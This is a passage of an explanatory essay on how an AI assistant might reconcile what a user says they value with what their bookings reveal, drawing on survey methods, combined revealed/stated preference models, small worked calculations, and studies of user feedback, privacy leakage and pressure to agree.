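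For a single user, a better remedy is to make them choose between options that look equally good. In the 1950s the psychologist Allen Edwards designed a personality questionnaire that paired statements of similar desirability, so that neither choice was more flattering. Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow concluded in a 2019 meta-analysis that people inflate their scores only slightly on such questionnaires, even when a job may depend on the result.

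Asking people to choose between desirable qualities addresses a problem with the PRISM questionnaire, in which participants gave high average importance ratings to helpfulness (89.6 out of 100), factual accuracy (88.7) and fluent writing (86.8). Chen and colleagues report that 33 of the 1,396 participants gave all seven qualities the same rating. An assistant learns almost nothing from hearing that its user wants answers to be both helpful and accurate. It would learn more by asking whether they prefer a clear recommendation that may be wrong or a list of possibilities that leaves the decision to them. However, such questions reveal only the order of a person's priorities, so someone who cares intensely about both options can give the same answer as someone who barely cares about either.

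### When the answer depends on the day

An AI system can correct for tiredness, hunger and passing moods by asking again, but it has to ask on another day. In one of the two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants chose which patient should get a kidney. After every choice, a window told them which patient they were about to pick and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of cases, yet over two weeks the same people went against their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time when the case was controversial. Asking people to confirm a choice immediately therefore seems to catch little besides accidental clicks.

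Suppose a user goes against their usual answer 20% of the time, and that one day's answer doesn't affect the next. An assistant that asks once will record the unusual answer 20% of the time. If it asks on three days and takes the majority, the figure falls to

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 10\%$$

and with five days it falls to about 6%. That is a lot of questions for one preference, and most preferences don't need them. When a case was uncontroversial, participants in the same experiment were at least 99% consistent. An assistant can save its repeat questions for close calls, which it may be able to recognise because people tend to answer them more slowly.

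The majority of a user's answers is the wrong summary if the user has changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues suggest telling people when their answers are inconsistent, which would give them a chance to say they have changed their mind, but the researchers didn't test this.

### When the question is too general

Chen and colleagues compared the general priorities people stated for a chatbot, such as creativity or safety, with their specific complaints. Only the complaints predicted whether people rewarded longer or shorter answers. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The questionnaire on priorities did not cover length, although length, formatting and refusals were related to the ratings at least as strongly as the textual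 features meant to capture the qualities it did cover.

This is a correlation in existing data, so it doesn't show that an assistant would do better by asking about length, but it does suggest asking about things a person can point to in the answer they are reading.

A language model can also make up specific cases during the conversation. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) describes a model that bids on a person's behalf in an auction. The model asks open questions about what the person wants and estimates what particular bundles of goods would be worth to them.

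Transport researchers have a method that would suit an assistant with access to past bookings. They ask about a trip somebody really made, but with the chosen option made worse or a rejected one made better. The assistant could write: "In March you paid $240 for the direct flight when one with a stop was $180. Would you still have taken it at $300?" In 2019 Chiu and Guevara tried this with commuters. Ordinary hypothetical questions understated how much people would pay to save time. Questions built on a real trip gave values statistically indistinguishable from those implied by actual travel, and predicted other real trips better.

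### Estimating one set of tastes from two sources

Better questions can bring people's answers closer to their behaviour, but the two will sometimes still differ. An assistant that has both needs a way to combine them.

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed the method that transport researchers still use in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Let $x$ be the features of an option, such as its price and travel time. The attraction of the option to a person when they act, $U_a$, and when they answer a survey, $U_s$, is

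$$U_a = \theta x + c_a + \varepsilon_a$$

$$U_s = \theta x + c_s + \varepsilon_s$$

The taste weights θ are the same in both equations, so if an hour's delay is as bad as losing $15 in real life, it is equally bad in the survey. The terms $c_a$ and $c_s$ contain effects specific to one source, such as a tendency to favour any new service that a survey describes. The last terms are noise.

The two sources may differ in how noisy they are, so the model includes a scale factor μ. It works like β in the earlier formula for noisy choice, with β set to 1 for real choices and to μ for survey answers. A μ below 1 means the survey answers are noisier. For example, if μ = 0.5 and option A is ahead by one unit, people pick A 73% of the time in real life and 62% in the survey. Researchers then find the values of θ, $c_a$, $c_s$ and μ that make all the trips and answers most probable. To predict behaviour,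 they use only the first equation, adding a term from the survey if they want to know about something that doesn't exist yet.

In an early application of the method, *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada studied a Japanese railway on which 4 of the 26 daily trains had superior carriages and were always full. The operator wanted to know how many people would switch from buses and cars if it upgraded more trains. Nobody could work this out from past trips, so the researchers asked bus and car passengers what they would do with 13 such trains a day. The combined model predicted about 290,000 additional rail trips a year, raising the railway's share of travel from 73.5% to 77.4%.

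The same example shows where the method can go wrong. An hour saved on a business journey was worth about 1,500 yen judging by real trips, about 400 judging by the survey, and about 560 in the combined model. Morikawa and colleagues report how well each model fits, which makes it possible to test whether the two sources share the same weights. Fitting them separately improves the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, from −427.59 to −420.43. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 14.3. If the weights were the same, a test with three additional parameters would give a statistic above 7.8 only 5% of the time. Some people gave several answers, so the test somewhat overstates the evidence. The weights seem to differ between the survey and the trips, and the combined model's 560 yen is a compromise between them.

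For the same reason, the method can't resolve a conflict between what a traveller says and what they book. It allows for noise and for a bias towards a whole option, such as the train, but not for a traveller who overstates how much they care about cost, because that is a bias in θ.

### A statement of 8 and behaviour of 4

In the two equations from the beginning, $s = v + b_s + e_s$ and $a = v + b_a + e_a$, the bias terms represent the traveller's conflict. Suppose the traveller's answers imply a weight on cost of $s = 8$ out of 10, and their bookings imply $a = 4$.

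First suppose the assistant knows the distortions. It knows that this person overstates the weight by 2 when asked ($b_s = +2$), and that their bookings understate it by 1 ($b_a = -1$), perhaps because the expensive option always comes first. The corrected values are then 8 − 2 = 6 and 4 + 1 = 5. What remains is noise. If its standard deviation is 2 for the statement and 1 for the bookings, the best combination weights each value by one over its variance:

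$$\hat{v} = \frac{6/2^2 + 5/1^2}{1/2^2 + 1/1^2} = \frac{1.5 + 5}{1.25} = 5.2$$

The result is closer to 5 because the bookings are less noisy. Its standard deviation is about 0.9, slightly lower than that of the bookings alone.

Now suppose the assistant doesn't know the distortions. Leaving noise aside, the true value could be 4, 8 or anything in between. More data of the same two kinds would reduce only the noise, so it wouldn't narrow that range.

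If the assistant ignores the distortions and averages 8 and 4, weighting each by how noisy it is, it gets 4.8. After a hundred observations of each kind, it will report a standard deviation of only 0.09, which is dangerously misleading because it leaves out the distortions.

In practice an assistant would probably know something about distortions in other people. Suppose that overstatement averages 2 across users and understatement in bookings averages 1, each with a standard deviation of 2 between people. The estimate becomes 5.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Even unlimited data on this traveller can't bring the standard deviation below 1.4, because the data don't show how this traveller's distortions differ from the average, and the assistant should report that uncertainty.

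### What could settle it

One kind of additional evidence is a choice that the assistant has good reason to trust. Suppose the traveller once spent an evening comparing every option for a family holiday, and a year later still thinks they chose well. If that booking implies a weight of 5, the stated weight was 3 too high and the weight implied by the usual bookings was 1 too low. The assistant can apply these corrections to other trips if the distortions are about the same there. It also has to assume that careful choices show what a person values, and behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

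The assistant can also change an incentive or another suspected cause of the gap and see whether the stated weight or the weight implied by the bookings changes. If it stops listing the expensive flight first and the implied weight rises from 4 to 6, the order of the list accounted for two points of the gap. If it tells the user that it will book by whatever rule they state, and the stated weight falls from 8 to 6, the other two points arose because the user's earlier answers had no consequences. Agreement at 6 would be good evidence that 6 is the right weight, though a distortion that affected answers and bookings equally would remain.

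The third possibility is to ask about the conflict. Asking "How important is cost to you?" again would only produce another 8. Asking "You said that cost matters most, but you took the more expensive flight five times. Why was that?" can bring out facts that are in neither set of data. The traveller may reply that their employer paid for those flights, in which case the bookings are weak evidence of how they spend their own money. Or they may say that they had a pay rise in spring and no longer mind the higher fares. These replies are also statements and can be flattering or wrong, but an assistant can check some of them, for instance by looking at who paid.

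### Ask, observe and check

These ideas suggest a procedure for an assistant whose user says one thing and does another.

1. Ask about a specific choice, with real prices, before acting.
2. Observe what the user does, including cancellations and complaints.
3. When the two conflict in a way that affects a decision, show the user both pieces of evidence without explaining them.
4. Ask which one they want the assistant to follow, and accept "it depends" or "neither" as an answer.
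5. While there is doubt, choose actions that the user can undo.

The assistant can weigh the cost of the last step against the waste it might prevent. Suppose a refundable ticket costs $30 more than a nonrefundable one, which would waste $200 if the user rejected it. If there is a 25% chance of that, the expected waste is $50, so the refundable ticket is worth buying. If the user's explanation lowers the chance to 10%, the expected waste is $20, and the nonrefundable ticket makes more sense.

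*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes something similar. Assistants would keep a structured record of what a user is trying to achieve, point out when a request works against a wider goal, and let the user revise the record as they go. The paper is a design proposal, and nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure above.

The closest experiment is by Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*. Their program first had a language model list reasons for choosing between pairs of options, then condensed these into ten dimensions with plain names, such as "emotional depth" for films. Participants then made 20 choices, either between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. After each choice, some saw three inferences the program had made about them, for instance that they love highly emotional films. One group could confirm or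 remove each inference, while another could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

The researchers compared the program's predictions with and without this feedback, using choices they had held back:

| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

So letting people correct what a system has inferred from their choices can make it more accurate. For films, however, confirming and removing inferences did not improve accuracy. Participants still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their feedback, and rated its predictions as more accurate. A developer who only asked users whether they liked the feature would have thought it was a success.

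The experiment doesn't cover the traveller's situation, because the inferences came from choices alone and no one had to reconcile them with an earlier statement. The choices were also hypothetical, so the feedback may have made the program better at predicting what people say they would watch.

### What checking costs

Every question takes up the user's time. The session in the experiment with dilemmas took participants about 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long answering questions about a flight. An assistant can limit the burden by asking only when the answer could change what it does and the stakes justify it. If two hotels differ by $3, it should pick one without asking. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that feedback helped most after the first few choices and that its advantage faded as choices accumulated, which is a reason to ask more in the first weeks and less later.

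To notice a mismatch, the assistant also needs a record of what the user said and did, and it will find more mismatches with a more complete record. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents an assistant that infers people's motives from their behaviour, describes a growing body of work in favour of passively watching users across many contexts. One such system processes everything people do on their computers.

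Such a record can leak even if nobody breaks into it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an assistant's ordinary answers can disclose what it has stored. In one example, a user asked for lesser-known places in Iceland and got a list of good spots for photographs, from which an observer could infer an interest in travel photography. That disclosure is harmless, but the third step of the procedure would be more harmful for Max, the gambler who shares an account with his wife, because a message contrasting his promise to quit with his Saturday requests would reveal to her what he was hiding.

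It isn't clear that users benefit much from having their behaviour recorded. In the PRISM data, where people had a median of six conversations, Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of which response someone would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general like improved them by 1.11 points. Longer records might help more, as might records of choices on which people differ more than they do on chatbot answers, but a developer should have to show this before collecting them.

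The drawback that is hardest to see is pressure to agree with the assistant. People in Barari and colleagues' experiment went along with some wrong summaries of their own answers, and a reading of someone's character may be harder to dispute than a summary. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) returns to the experiment in which Yun and colleagues showed people a chart of their values that a chatbot had based on a month of chat. Participants could compare it with a chart from their own questionnaire and read the chatbot's reasons for each score. The process changed how they saw themselves. They may have learned something true or adopted a plausible story, and their agreement afterwards would look the same either way.

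Showing people evidence of their past choices can also put pressure on their answers. After choosing between two things they like equally, people tend to rate the one they chose higher and the other lower. A traveller shown five of their expensive bookings in a row may start to defend them.

How much an endorsement is worth depends on how readily people endorse mistakes. Suppose that users accept a correct reading of their values 90% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, and that the assistant's readings are right half the time. When a user says yes, the probability that the reading is right is

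$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 64\%$$

which is not much better than the 50% it started from. Researchers could measure the second figure by showing volunteers, who know that some of the readings are false, a mixture of real and invented ones. An assistant can reduce it by asking for the user's own explanation before offering one, and by not selecting an answer in advance. In the part of Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment with the five-step scale, the program had already marked a level for each inference, and participants who agreed, or were in a hurry, could leave it where it was.
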